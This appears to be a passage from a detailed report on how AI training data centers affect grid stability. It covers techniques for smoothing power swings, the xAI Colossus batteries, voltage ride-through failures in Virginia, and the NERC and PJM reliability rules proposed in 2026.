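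The stronger reason for concern is that planners cannot yet predict these events. Cheerla, an independent researcher, reviewed 160 documents and found no case in which a model of a particular data center was shown to predict a new disturbance correctly without further adjustment. Two studies compared a standard model with real events, and both found a mismatch. Adjusting the model to fit each event reduced the error, but nobody tested the adjusted version on a different event. Cheerla classified all the documents alone, and companies may have successful tests that they have not published. Even so, the operators' procedures that Cheerla examined do not include comparing a data center's model with its measured behavior, a check that power plants have to pass.

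One site in Dominion's territory shows why the depth of a voltage dip alone doesn't reliably predict how much load a data center will drop. The site dropped about 20 percent of its load when voltage fell to 0.72 per unit for 67 milliseconds. In another event, voltage fell less, to 0.75 per unit for 75 milliseconds, but the site dropped all of its load. The slightly longer dip may explain the difference, or the owner may have changed the settings between the two events.

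Both views can be right because they concern different limits. Measurements and simulations both show that the frequency margin is large in the East and substantial in the West. The voltage margin around a dense cluster of data centers depends on settings that planners mostly don't have. Cheerla points out that studying one site at a time cannot reproduce the second wave of July 2026, in which some data centers caused others to disconnect. Only a study of the whole cluster, including the high-voltage limits of its data centers and the nearby power plants, would show how close that event came to the Spanish pattern.

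## Smoothing the load inside the data center

A data center's owner can flatten load swings with storage, which takes in energy when the chips pause and returns it when they resume. The owner can also keep the chips drawing power through the pauses, which needs little extra equipment but wastes electricity. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, because the swings last anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

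| Method | Changes it can smooth | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitors in server power supplies | up to about 60 milliseconds | hold very little energy |
| Ramp limits and a minimum draw, set on the chip | milliseconds to minutes | wastes electricity |
| Dummy computation | tens of milliseconds to minutes | wastes electricity and slows training |
| Batteries in the server rack | up to a few minutes | extra hardware in every rack |
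| Site batteries | seconds to hours, or faster with suitable controls | leave equipment inside the site exposed |
| Flywheels | seconds to minutes | lose energy constantly to friction |
| Synchronous condensers | brief changes in voltage | cannot flatten a swing that lasts seconds |

### The storage needed for a 500 MW swing

Suppose a campus draws 500 MW more for two seconds, then 500 MW less for two seconds, over and over. To keep the draw from the grid constant, storage has to supply 250 MW in the high phase and absorb 250 MW in the low one:

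250 MW × 2 seconds = 500 megajoules, or about 139 kilowatt-hours

An average US home uses 139 kilowatt-hours of electricity in about five days. But a battery holding only that much would have to empty in two seconds, which ordinary batteries cannot do. The owner therefore has to buy a battery large enough to deliver 250 MW, which stores far more energy than one swing needs.

The swing repeats 21,600 times a day, or nearly 8 million times a year. Each day the battery discharges 3,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in total and takes in the same amount. How hard this is on the battery depends on its size:

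| Battery able to deliver 250 MW | Energy stored | Share used in each swing | Equivalent full discharges per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 5 minutes, like a typical UPS | 21 MWh | 0.7% | 144 |
| For 2 hours | 500 MWh | 0.03% | 6 |

Batteries age as charge moves through them. Shallow cycles near half charge do much less harm per unit of energy than deep ones, but the small battery in this example moves as much energy in a day as it would in almost five months if it were fully discharged once a day. That probably helps explain why smoothing batteries in the Bloomberg report needed replacing within months or weeks.

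Tesla's *Battery Storage Applications at Data Centers* (2025), a sales presentation to an ERCOT working group, estimates that a battery used to smooth AI load would last about one year if it is a five-minute UPS battery and 20 years if it is a two-hour battery. The lifetimes differ by about as much as the battery sizes, so the comparison is plausible, although Tesla sells the two-hour kind. *EasyRider*, by researchers at Stanford, suggests that heavy use could shorten the 20 years considerably. Its model predicts a life of about 60 years for a battery cycled at a rate that would take 20 hours to discharge it fully, and about a decade at a four-hour rate. On the same trend, the two-hour battery in the example would last about five years, because it works at a two-hour rate around the clock. Few training jobs would swing by the full 500 MW all day, though, and Tesla doesn't give the swings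 it assumed.

### Nvidia's capacitors and chip controls

Nvidia has built smoothing into its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes three mechanisms for different parts of a job. At the start, a cap on each chip's power rises gradually, at a rate the grid can follow. During training, capacitors in the power supplies charge when the chips draw little and discharge when they draw a lot. When work stops, a "burner" keeps the chips drawing power, then tapers off if the job doesn't resume.

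Nvidia measured the effect on one power shelf (a group of power supplies) in a previous-generation GB200 rack while the rack trained a language model. With the new power supplies, peak draw from the grid was 30 percent lower than with the old ones, and the fast fluctuations largely disappeared. The measurement comes from the vendor and covers only part of one rack. Santiago Grijalva, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, told Utility Dive that the technology was "a moderate big deal" because of Nvidia's dominance, but that it was limited to the company's high-end systems.

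The capacitors also hold too little energy to smooth the slow swings that can excite oscillations between regions. They store 65 joules per GPU, enough to offset a 1,000-watt drop in a chip's draw for 65 milliseconds. Flattening a swing of that size, with two seconds high and two seconds low, would take 1,000 joules per GPU. That is about 15 times as much storage, and the capacitors already take up about half the volume of the power supply. The 30 percent reduction is therefore good evidence about short spikes but little evidence about swings at 0.2 or 0.4 Hz.

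Chip controls can cover those longer gaps. The owner of a GB200 can set how fast the chip's power may rise or fall, the minimum power it draws, and how long it stays at that minimum after work stops. Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real chips with an artificial workload and a minimum of 65 percent of rated power. In their simulation using power readings from a real training job, a 90 percent minimum raised energy use by 10.5 percent.

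That floor cannot be set above 90 percent of rated power, and the chips can still briefly reach at least 110 percent, so their power can vary by a fifth of the rating. For chips rated at 500 MW in total, that is a swing of 100 MW, or about 50 MW if the power supplies smooth out the brief peaks. Southern Company limits slow swings to 10 MW in each frequency step. The feature also wears out with use, so each chip has a counter that tracks its remaining life. Choukse and colleagues consider the expected life reasonable against a GPU's typical five years, but they had no long-term data.

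### Dummy computation

Software can fill the same gaps by giving idle chips calculations that serve no other purpose. In the example, filling 500 MW of missing load for half of every cycle adds 250 MW to the site's average draw. That is about 40 percent of Boston's average use by the earlier estimate. Over a year, the added load uses about 2.2 million MWh, which costs $219 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

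Actual waste should be lower, because chips usually pause for less than half of each step. In simulations by Choukse and colleagues, the chip controls had an overhead of 10.5 percent. At that rate, a site that otherwise averaged 1,000 MW would waste 105 MW, costing about $92 million a year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, also estimates a cost in the tens of millions of dollars at gigawatt scale.

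Dummy work also competes with the training job for the chips. Microsoft's version, Firefly, checks each GPU's activity every millisecond, starts multiplying matrices when activity drops, and backs off when the real work resumes. It slowed training by less than 5 percent, but the monitoring used many processor cores. A fault in the dummy work can also crash the training job, causing the drop in power that the software was supposed to prevent.

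*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes a simpler design that Meta chose for a 150 MW data center with 83,000 GB200 chips. Meta's monitoring was too slow to start and stop dummy work at the right moments, so the dummy work runs all the time. It yields to the training job when its own instructions begin to take longer, a sign that the job needs the chip. The dummy work can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU, or about 66 MW across the site.

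Meta reports that the pulses from training disappeared and that the slowdown was under 3 percent. This is the best published evidence that smoothing can work across a large site, because it comes from a working cluster. The slowdown is still considerable, since 3 percent of the cluster's computing is the work of about 2,500 GPUs. Meta doesn't report how much electricity the dummy work used. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* addresses the monitoring problem with a signal that shows within milliseconds whether a GPU is busy.

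### Batteries in the rack

A battery next to the servers avoids most of this waste and protects the equipment between the rack and the grid. The prototype in *EasyRider* smooths the fastest changes with a filter of capacitors and coils, and slower ones with a lithium battery. Analog circuits control the battery directly, because software can take up to a second to detect a change. Software only keeps the battery near half charge, so that it can always absorb or supply power.

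The 10-kilowatt prototype limited changes in its power draw to 10 percent of its rating per second. In a test on an old two-GPU server, it used 19 percent less energy than dummy computation. That figure may not apply to a modern cluster, because much of the saving came from avoiding the dummy software's warm-up period.

Parts for the prototype cost $3,500, or 35 cents per watt. At that price, equipping 30 MW of servers would cost $10.5 million. The Stanford team estimates that avoiding 5 percent waste at a site of that size would save $1.3 million a year, so recovering the cost of the batteries would take eight years. Avoiding 10.5 percent waste would shorten that to about four. A typical GPU lasts five years, between the two payback times, so an owner may not buy the batteries for the electricity savings alone. The team expects a production version to cost less, partly because the prototype's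 battery is larger than it needs to be.

Smoothing a sudden stop takes more stored energy than smoothing the regular swings. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the same prototype's electronics and uses a power trace from a 40 MW cluster. When a fault halted the training job, power fell at up to 193.7 MW per second. A 200 MW gas turbine built for balancing may be able to change its output by only 0.5 MW per second. The paper's filter limits the change in power to 2 MW per second.

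At that rate, if a 40 MW cluster stopped completely, its draw from the grid would take 20 seconds to fall to zero, and its batteries would have to absorb 400 megajoules. That is almost as much as the regular 500 MW swing requires at a site many times larger. Storage for such stops would sit mostly unused, so Choukse and colleagues suggest using chip controls for starts and stops and rack storage for the regular swings.

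### Site batteries and the Colossus case

A site battery connects near the substation and smooths the whole facility's load. *EasyRider* lists three disadvantages. The swings still pass through the site's internal wiring and power equipment, the owner has to buy a battery sized for the site's eventual peak before the servers arrive, and one failure can expose the grid to the entire swing. Even so, xAI chose this approach for Colossus.

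Elon Musk, who runs both Tesla and xAI's parent company, said in August 2024 that the site's power was shifting by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. By May 2025, the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had 150 MW of Tesla's Megapack batteries, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The chamber, a business group, mentions only two uses for the batteries, backup power and reducing demand when the grid is short of power. Tesla also lists load smoothing, and one of Malik's sources said the batteries were there to protect the turbines. The same battery can do all of these jobs, though not always at once.

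The batteries could deliver more than seven times the swing Musk described, so the harder problem was speed. An ordinary controller measures the load and then sends the battery a command, which is too slow when power shifts several times a second. Tesla adds grid-forming control, in which the battery's electronics hold their own voltage steady, so when the load suddenly changes, the battery supplies or absorbs part of the difference in current without waiting for a command.

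Tesla says this removes at least 70 percent of the variation. Its presentation includes a test on more than 25 MW of AI training load, in which a generator's output, frequency and vibration became steadier once the batteries were on. The presentation doesn't identify the site, so it's unclear whether the test took place at Colossus. A 70 percent cut would reduce a 20 MW swing to 6 MW, but a 500 MW swing would still be 150 MW.

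Less is known about Colossus 2, xAI's newer and larger campus. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Megapacks in a satellite image from July 2026. If each matches the model in Tesla's presentation, together they can deliver 1,440 MW and store 2,880 MWh. Neither company has confirmed the number or the specifications, according to Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026). The article also says the batteries could let the campus leave the grid for four hours when asked by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that supplies the region. At full power the batteries would last two hours, so to last four they could deliver an average of about 720 MW.

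Until recently, gas turbines at a linked site carried much of the load, and the swings mainly affected those turbines. On November 29, 2026, Musk wrote that a new link to TVA would add almost 1,000 MW. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported two days later that the campus was connected. TVA has not given its own figure, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). No grid-side recording from either campus appears to be public, so the batteries' effect on the grid is unknown.

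### Flywheels and synchronous condensers

A flywheel stores energy in a spinning mass and wears little over millions of small cycles, so it suits regular power swings. Power electronics let it speed up and slow down freely while the grid stays at 60 Hz. Because energy grows with the square of speed, a flywheel that slows to half speed gives up three quarters of its energy. A set of flywheels storing about 670 megajoules could therefore cover the 500 MW example. Several people told Malik that new data centers have too little equipment such as flywheels, batteries and capacitors because developers are in a hurry.

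A synchronous condenser looks similar, but its job is to add inertia and to steady the voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power. It is a generator without a turbine, and because it spins in step with the grid, it can release very little of its stored energy. If it stores 500 megajoules and the grid's frequency falls from 60 to 59.9 Hz, it releases less than 2 megajoules. It can reduce the voltage flicker that a swing causes nearby, but the swing in real power still reaches the grid.

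### The federal test site

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a federal laboratory near Denver, can test such equipment without risking a real grid. Its main platform has two simulators, rated at 20 and 7 MW, that can act as a grid or as an AI data center, according to a 2026 presentation by the laboratory. Engineers can connect one to each side of a device and apply an AI training load and a grid disturbance at the same time.

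The laboratory's *Evaluating Mixed Energy Resources To Meet Dynamic Power Demand of Data Centers* (O'Neil, 2026) describes a test grid whose load followed measurements from a large US data services company. Batteries and fuel cells handled the fast swings while turbines ran steadily. This result supports using storage to protect turbines at sites that generate their own power.

The other test involves a UPS from ON.energy, whose chief, Cooper, argued for firm ride-through rules. Unlike a conventional UPS, it works at the higher voltage near the substation and also smooths the load. In early 2026, the laboratory tested it with surges from 30 to 100 percent of its capacity at intervals of 10 milliseconds to one second. McDermott-Murphy (2026) reports in *Could a New Kind of Power Supply Help Make Data Centers Grid-Friendly?* that the unit withstood them, but gives no figure for how much of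 each surge reached the simulated grid. Tests with grid faults were still to come in March.

In May, the laboratory opened Agora, a test bed for large loads with a 2 MW grid simulator. The Department of Energy and industry partners paid for it, and companies including Schneider Electric are already using it. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' announcement, *NLR Launches Agora, First-of-Its-Kind Large-Load Grid Integration Test Bed* (2026), includes no smoothing results. Even the 20 MW simulator is small compared with a 1,000 MW campus, so these tests can show whether a device works but not how hundreds of devices would interact.

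### Why smooth loads can still disconnect

Smoothing does not change how a UPS or cooling drive reacts to a voltage dip, so a site with a steady load can still disconnect. Dummy computation can even increase the amount of load the grid loses when that happens. If a site spends equal time at 500 and 1,000 MW, the grid loses 750 MW on average when it disconnects, but 1,000 MW if dummy computation keeps the site at its peak.

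To guard against swings, Choukse and colleagues propose a monitoring system that detects dangerous frequencies in a site's power and first slows the chips. If that fails, the system cuts off circuits. At a large site, it would have to do this gradually to avoid replacing a swing with a sudden loss of load.

Nvidia's capacitors store roughly enough energy to carry a GPU through a short voltage dip. In the Virginia dips of July 2024, voltage fell as low as 0.25 per unit, and the longest dip lasted 66 milliseconds. In a dip that deep and that long, a GPU drawing 1,000 watts would have been short about 50 joules, and the capacitors store 65 joules per GPU. But Nvidia uses them only to smooth the load, and they might be half empty when a dip arrived. A UPS closer to the grid could also transfer the whole site to its battery.

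A large site battery can help with both problems. In Tesla's example, a fault lasting 0.15 seconds makes the data center's UPS units switch to their own batteries. About 30 milliseconds after voltage recovers, the Megapacks start charging at the rate the servers had been drawing, so the grid sees almost the same load as before. The charging tapers off as the servers return to grid power. The owner doesn't have to change any UPS settings, and the Megapacks respond well within the quarter of a second Texas gives sites to begin returning load. ON.energy's design instead places the battery between the grid and the servers, so the servers never need to switch to backup power.

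The battery has to be as powerful as the load it replaces, and it needs room to charge, so the owner can't keep it full for backup power. At a 300 MW site, a two-hour battery at half charge could replace the servers' demand for one hour. That would have been enough in July 2026, when the load returned within 30 minutes, but not in July 2024, when most of the load stayed off the grid for hours. Even in 2024, the battery could have reduced its charging slowly to give power plants time to adjust.

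## The federal and PJM rules proposed in 2026

No federal rule yet requires a data center to install such a battery or even change a UPS setting. NERC can enforce standards only against organizations on its register, which in 2026 still had no category for companies that own or run data centers. NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (March 2026) identified gaps in both voltage and frequency ride-through.

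Some utilities had begun to set their own conditions, but these differed widely. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), a presentation to a PJM committee, describes two of them. Dominion requires customers to show that they can ride through at least six automatic reconnection attempts lasting 50 to 70 milliseconds each. American Electric Power (AEP), another utility in PJM's territory, requires customers to ride through only two voltage excursions in a row. In Virginia in 2024, most of the lost load disconnected on the third voltage dip, and a site built to AEP's minimum could have done the same.

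FERC used two parts of the Federal Power Act to address the gap. Under section 215, reliability standards can bind anyone who uses the high-voltage grid, so FERC ordered NERC to write standards for data centers. Under section 206, FERC can change a grid operator's terms for transmission service, so it ordered PJM to justify or revise its terms. NERC's standards would apply across the country, including Texas, but PJM's rules could require ride-through sooner.

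### NERC's first standards for data centers

NERC launched Project 2026-02 on computational loads on March 18, 2026. Two weeks later it proposed adding a single category, "Computational Load Entity", to its register. According to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), the category would have included sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60,000 volts, if they had more than 1 MW of computing equipment.

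The version that went to a final vote in October covers fewer sites. Its threshold is 50 MW, at a connection of at least 100,000 volts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In a separate FERC proceeding, New Mexico's utility commission had proposed a 50 MW threshold, the Michigan utility DTE had recommended one between 50 and 100 MW, and the Illinois attorney general had supported either 20 or 50 MW.

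NERC also split the category in two, which makes sense because one company often owns a data center while another runs it. Mali (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, quotes the August definitions, under which a Computational Load Owner "owns and maintains" a site and a Computational Load Operator operates it. A site qualifies if it mainly contains computing equipment, whether for AI, ordinary software or cryptocurrency mining.

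The three new standards mostly concern information and procedures:

| Standard | What it covers | Problem it could help with |
|---|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Conditions for connecting, studies, tests of new sites, later changes, model data | Planners' models of data centers are often inadequate |
| CLO-002 | Data for grid operators, communication, response to operators' instructions | Grid operators may have no direct contact with a site |
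| CLO-003 | Coordination of protection settings, recording of disturbances | Utilities could see that load had left in 2024 but not why |

Judging by the subjects of the proposed standards, CLO-002 would mainly affect operators, while owners would do much of the work on models and protection settings. NERC's drafters adapted much of the language from existing standards. Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, lists the rules on protection coordination and disturbance monitoring as the sources for CLO-003.

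On July 16, FERC made the project compulsory. FERC's *Summaries July 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026) gives a deadline of December 31 for both the standards and the changes to NERC's register. NERC had already told FERC that it planned to file by that date, so the order mainly made NERC's own schedule legally binding. The order did not directly set any requirements for data centers (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*, 2026).

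Comments and the first ballot closed on September 18. The standards had passed their final ballot by October 15 (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC's process normally requires a two-thirds majority, weighted by industry segment, so support must have extended well beyond one part of the industry. NERC filed its proposal with FERC in November, ahead of the deadline.

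FERC does not appear to have ruled on the proposal by early December. It has to approve both the standards and the new registration categories, because a standard for "Computational Load Owners" is not binding until NERC can register them.

### Why ride-through has to wait until 2027

A data center could comply with all three standards and still switch to backup power at every voltage dip. According to ERCOT (2026), NERC limited the first phase of the project to steps it could complete in 2026 and left out technical details that were still evolving or might need to vary by region.

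That was a reasonable way to meet the deadline, but it postponed the requirement most relevant to the Virginia disconnections. PJM expects NERC to take up minimum ride-through requirements in 2027. Utility Dive reports that David Souder, PJM's executive director of system operations, told a meeting that "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system."

CLO-003 might help in the meantime, because a duty to coordinate protection settings could expose mismatches like the one in Virginia, where Dominion's reconnection sequence interacted badly with data center controls that counted voltage dips. That will depend on whether a counter inside a UPS qualifies as a protection setting under the standard.

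NERC has begun the technical work on ride-through. Its draft guideline on large loads, published in May 2026, only makes recommendations. On July 30, a NERC technical committee approved a roadmap for requesting new standards on computational loads, according to Mali. In late August, NERC published a draft in which its working group on large loads requests mandatory standards for how these sites should behave during disturbances, and it took comments until September 24. Egan and Choi plot a proposed voltage curve from that request beside the curves for Texas and for wind, solar and battery plants.

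The first phase took about eight months from launch to filing. If work on the ride-through standard started at the beginning of 2027 and took as long, NERC would file it that autumn. FERC would then need time to review it, and sites would need time to comply, so a national requirement seems unlikely to bind many data centers before 2028. Utility Dive reports that NERC must submit a plan for the additional standards by March 2027, which should give a better idea of the timing.

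### What PJM proposed

The PJM proposal began with FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued on June 18, about five weeks before the 3,800 MW disconnection. Most of the order concerns how PJM studies large loads and who pays for new transmission lines. But FERC also found that PJM's tariff, which sets the terms of transmission service, lacked operating requirements for large loads, including a ride-through requirement and a limit on ramp rate (how fast a site's draw rises or falls).

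FERC issued similar orders to other regional grid operators. The orders apply only to those operators, according to the law firm White & Case. Utilities in much of the Southeast and West run their own grids, so they have no equivalent order.

PJM published a draft on September 1 and presented it a week later. The July event had made the matter more urgent. Souder called that event the third of its kind in two years and said that "this type of operation is unsustainable", according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026).

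PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) applies to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 volts or more. It sets these voltage limits:

| Voltage (per unit) | Minimum time connected | Power the site may draw |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | none | no requirement |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1 second | normal |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | no time limit | normal |
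| 0.80 to below 0.90 | 2 seconds | may fall in proportion to voltage |
| 0.50 to below 0.80 | 0.5 seconds | may fall in proportion to voltage |
| Below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds | may fall as far as necessary |

Once voltage is back between 0.90 and 1.10 per unit, the site has two seconds to return to at least 90 percent of its earlier draw. A similar draft from MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, allows one second.

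PJM's condition about the upper voltage limit could delay the return of load when that load would help to lower the voltage. If so much load disconnects that voltage rises to 1.12 per unit, the two-second clock doesn't start until voltage has fallen below 1.10. The Texas rule starts the clock as soon as voltage rises above 0.90.

Under the frequency limits, a site must stay connected indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for a total of 299 seconds in any ten minutes if frequency goes as low as 57 Hz or as high as 61.8 Hz. Even the 3,800 MW loss raised frequency only to 60.092 Hz, so these limits leave a wide margin for the eastern grid.

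The draft also adopts the Texas restriction on controls that count dips. Where a counter is unavoidable, the same minimum of six dips in 90 seconds applies.

#### Existing and contracted sites

The main difference from Texas is that PJM would not permanently exempt existing sites. New sites would have to comply before they connect. Sites that are already running, under construction, under contract or being studied would have one year to comply, starting when the rule takes effect or when they open, whichever is later.

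This gives planned sites a generous deadline. A data center that signed its contract in 2026 and opened in June 2029 would not have to comply until June 2030, although its owner could probably have changed the equipment more cheaply before opening. PJM forecasts up to 30,000 MW of additional computing load by 2030, and developers may already have contracts or studies under way for much of it.

The draft has a faster procedure for dangerous cases. If PJM finds that an existing site is contributing to voltage instability or a cascading loss of load, the site must comply within 90 days, or sooner if PJM considers it necessary. PJM could have used this procedure against the sites in the second wave of July 2026, if high voltage did cause them to disconnect.

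#### From the draft to the filing

PJM filed its proposal on November 16. The start date moved from November 1, 2026, in the draft planning manual to January 16, 2027, so the deadline for sites already in operation moved from November 1, 2027, to January 16, 2028.

*PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026), PJM's announcement of the filing, describes the same 50 MW threshold and one-year transition as the draft and confirms that PJM has put off ramp-rate limits. It gives no voltage or frequency figures and does not mention the 90-day procedure, so the terms described above are from the September draft.

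PJM's draft puts the limits in a planning manual, and the tariff only refers to them. PJM can normally revise its manuals without FERC's approval, which would let it adjust the limits quickly as it learns more. But in June FERC criticized the tariff itself for not specifying ride-through requirements, and it could object if the final version still puts every number in a manual.

On December 2, Patel still described both the NERC and PJM filings as proposals. FERC does not appear to have acted on PJM's filing either.

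### Disputes over cost, speed, retrofits and jurisdiction

Parties may still formally object to PJM's filing. According to White & Case, they have 30 days to comment on grid operators' responses to the June orders, so comments on a November 16 filing would be due in mid-December. For now, their positions are known mainly from earlier comments to FERC, the dispute in Texas and PJM's own meetings.

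State regulators and consumer advocates told FERC that households might subsidize grid upgrades for data centers. FERC replied that it controls only transmission rates and that states decide how utilities recover those costs from retail customers. It wants PJM to publish the costs caused by large loads so that state regulators can assign them properly. FERC suggested that the transmission customer pay for monitoring and remote disconnection equipment. That customer is often the utility serving the data center, so the state would still influence who ultimately pays.

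Data center owners would pay for ride-through equipment inside their facilities. Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for PJM. At the mining companies' Texas figure of $1.6 million per megawatt, batteries for the roughly 10,000 MW of large computing load that PJM already serves would cost $16 billion. As in Texas, that is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since the draft does not require batteries and some sites may need only new settings.

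Data center companies mostly want to connect sooner. Microsoft and other companies raised study timelines and delays with FERC, and Tract, which develops land for data centers, supported a 60-day limit on studies. FERC thought 60 to 90 days reasonable. In November, PJM instead proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A longer review delays projects, but it could give engineers time to examine how a group of sites would react to the same fault.

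PJM wants to require ride-through before more load arrives, while NERC chose to wait until the technical details settle. If NERC later adopts a stricter curve, owners in PJM's territory might have to modify their equipment twice. PJM says it will adapt its requirements to future NERC standards, which keeps the rules consistent but doesn't remove that risk. The risk is smaller if NERC starts from the Texas rule, because PJM's draft closely resembles that rule.

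The best argument for requiring retrofits at existing sites is that those sites caused every recorded disconnection in Virginia. But in the June order, FERC wrote that it did not intend to disrupt "existing commercial arrangements" and asked for a reasonable implementation period. Owners who consider one year too short can quote that passage. PJM says in its draft, beside both the one-year and 90-day deadlines, that it is exploring extensions, and its engineers plan to work with owners on a transition.

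At some sites, the retrofit may only require changing settings to raise or remove a counter. Making a UPS keep drawing grid power during a moderate voltage dip is harder. When voltage falls to 0.60 per unit, a site would need 67 percent more current to keep drawing its normal power, but the draft caps the increase at 50 percent. The UPS therefore has to reduce its draw in a controlled way instead of dropping the whole load, which some older units may not be able to do. The draft also lacks Texas's exception for sites that move their load to batteries and return it to the grid within half a second.

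Each transmission owner could set stricter requirements than PJM's, so Dominion would not have to weaken its own. Data center companies would then face different rules from one utility to the next. To limit these differences, the draft requires utilities to have a reliability reason for stricter requirements and to treat similar sites alike.

States regulate retail electricity sales, and most data centers are retail customers. In October 2025, the Department of Energy asserted that FERC has authority over how large loads connect to the transmission system. In June 2026, FERC limited itself to transmission service, said it did not intend to intrude on state authority, and left open whether it has the broader authority the Department asserted.

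In October, FERC rejected most of a different PJM plan, which would have curtailed large loads that lacked matching new generation. It did so partly because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC also found that the plan appeared discriminatory.

The ride-through proposal looks legally safer because FERC had asked about such requirements. PJM also makes the transmission customer responsible for ensuring that a data center complies, which ties the duty to a service FERC regulates. But the draft also says that each large computational load "shall satisfy" the requirements, and a state could argue that this regulates a retail customer directly. NERC's standards avoid most of this difficulty because section 215 covers users of the grid.

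Owners could also argue that the rule discriminates by covering only computing load. PJM answers that other grid organizations have also concluded that computing sites pose distinct risks. The Virginia events support that answer, since the load lost there came from data centers.

### The proposals applied to past events

PJM says its standards would have "mitigated the impacts" of the July 2026 event if data centers had followed them. The table applies the September draft and NERC's first three standards to events described earlier.

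| Event | NERC's first standards | PJM's September draft |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024, about 1,500 MW lost, most of it for hours | Better models and recordings, but the loss still allowed | Sites covered by the rule must return within two seconds of each dip |
| June 2025, about 1,300 MW lost for up to 90 seconds | Same | Same two-second limit |
| July 2026, first wave of 2,970 MW | Same | Same two-second limit |
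| July 2026, second wave of 1,099 MW | Same | Sites must stay connected if voltage did not exceed 1.10 per unit |
| June 2022, 14.7 Hz oscillation | Recordings could help find the source sooner | No limit |
| Swings of 10 to 15 MW every 2.5 seconds | Recordings could reveal them | No limit |

PJM's claim holds up fairly well for the first wave. None of the 2024 dips lasted more than 66 milliseconds, and the draft requires sites to stay connected for 250 milliseconds at the voltages recorded then. Sites could still stop drawing power during each dip and for up to two seconds afterward. Thousands of megawatts of demand might therefore briefly drop off and return six times, causing a series of short disturbances instead of a long power surplus.

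Six dips in 81 seconds would have used the draft's entire allowance for counters. Because the draft counts swells as well as sags, a single brief rise in voltage could have been the seventh event and allowed a site to disconnect. Dominion's condition of six reconnection attempts leaves slightly more room, since the Virginia faults involved five attempts after the initial short circuit.

For the second wave, PJM's draft would be stricter than the Texas rule, which until 2028 lets some sites disconnect after five seconds above 1.08 per unit. PJM's readings from the 230,000-volt network probably peaked at or below 1.06 per unit, a level at which the draft would require sites to stay connected indefinitely. But if voltage at the sites themselves exceeded 1.10 per unit for more than a second, they could have disconnected legally.

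The size threshold might matter more than any of these limits. In July 2024, about 60 points lost an average of 25 MW each, half the threshold. The average per substation was 50 to 60 MW. How much of that load the rule would have covered depends on how PJM adds up neighboring buildings and whether it treats a site behind a utility's transformer as connected at the higher voltage. PJM estimates that it already serves about 10,000 MW of such load, which suggests it expects the rule to cover a large part of the Virginia clusters.

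The data center in Dominion's territory that lost 20 percent of its load at a voltage of 0.72 per unit would have complied with the draft, which permits a 28 percent reduction at that voltage. The same site would have violated the draft when it lost all its load at 0.75 per unit.

None of the proposals limits load swings, the subject of the blackout warning in Bloomberg's article. In June, FERC asked PJM about equipment to monitor load that changes too fast for conventional instruments to capture. Such equipment could detect a swing that repeats every few seconds. PJM plans to develop ramp-rate requirements in early 2027 and to seek its members' endorsement of a broader set of design limits that summer. A limit in megawatts per minute could miss swings that repeat every few seconds, but a cap on the size of swings at each frequency, like Southern Company's, would catch them.
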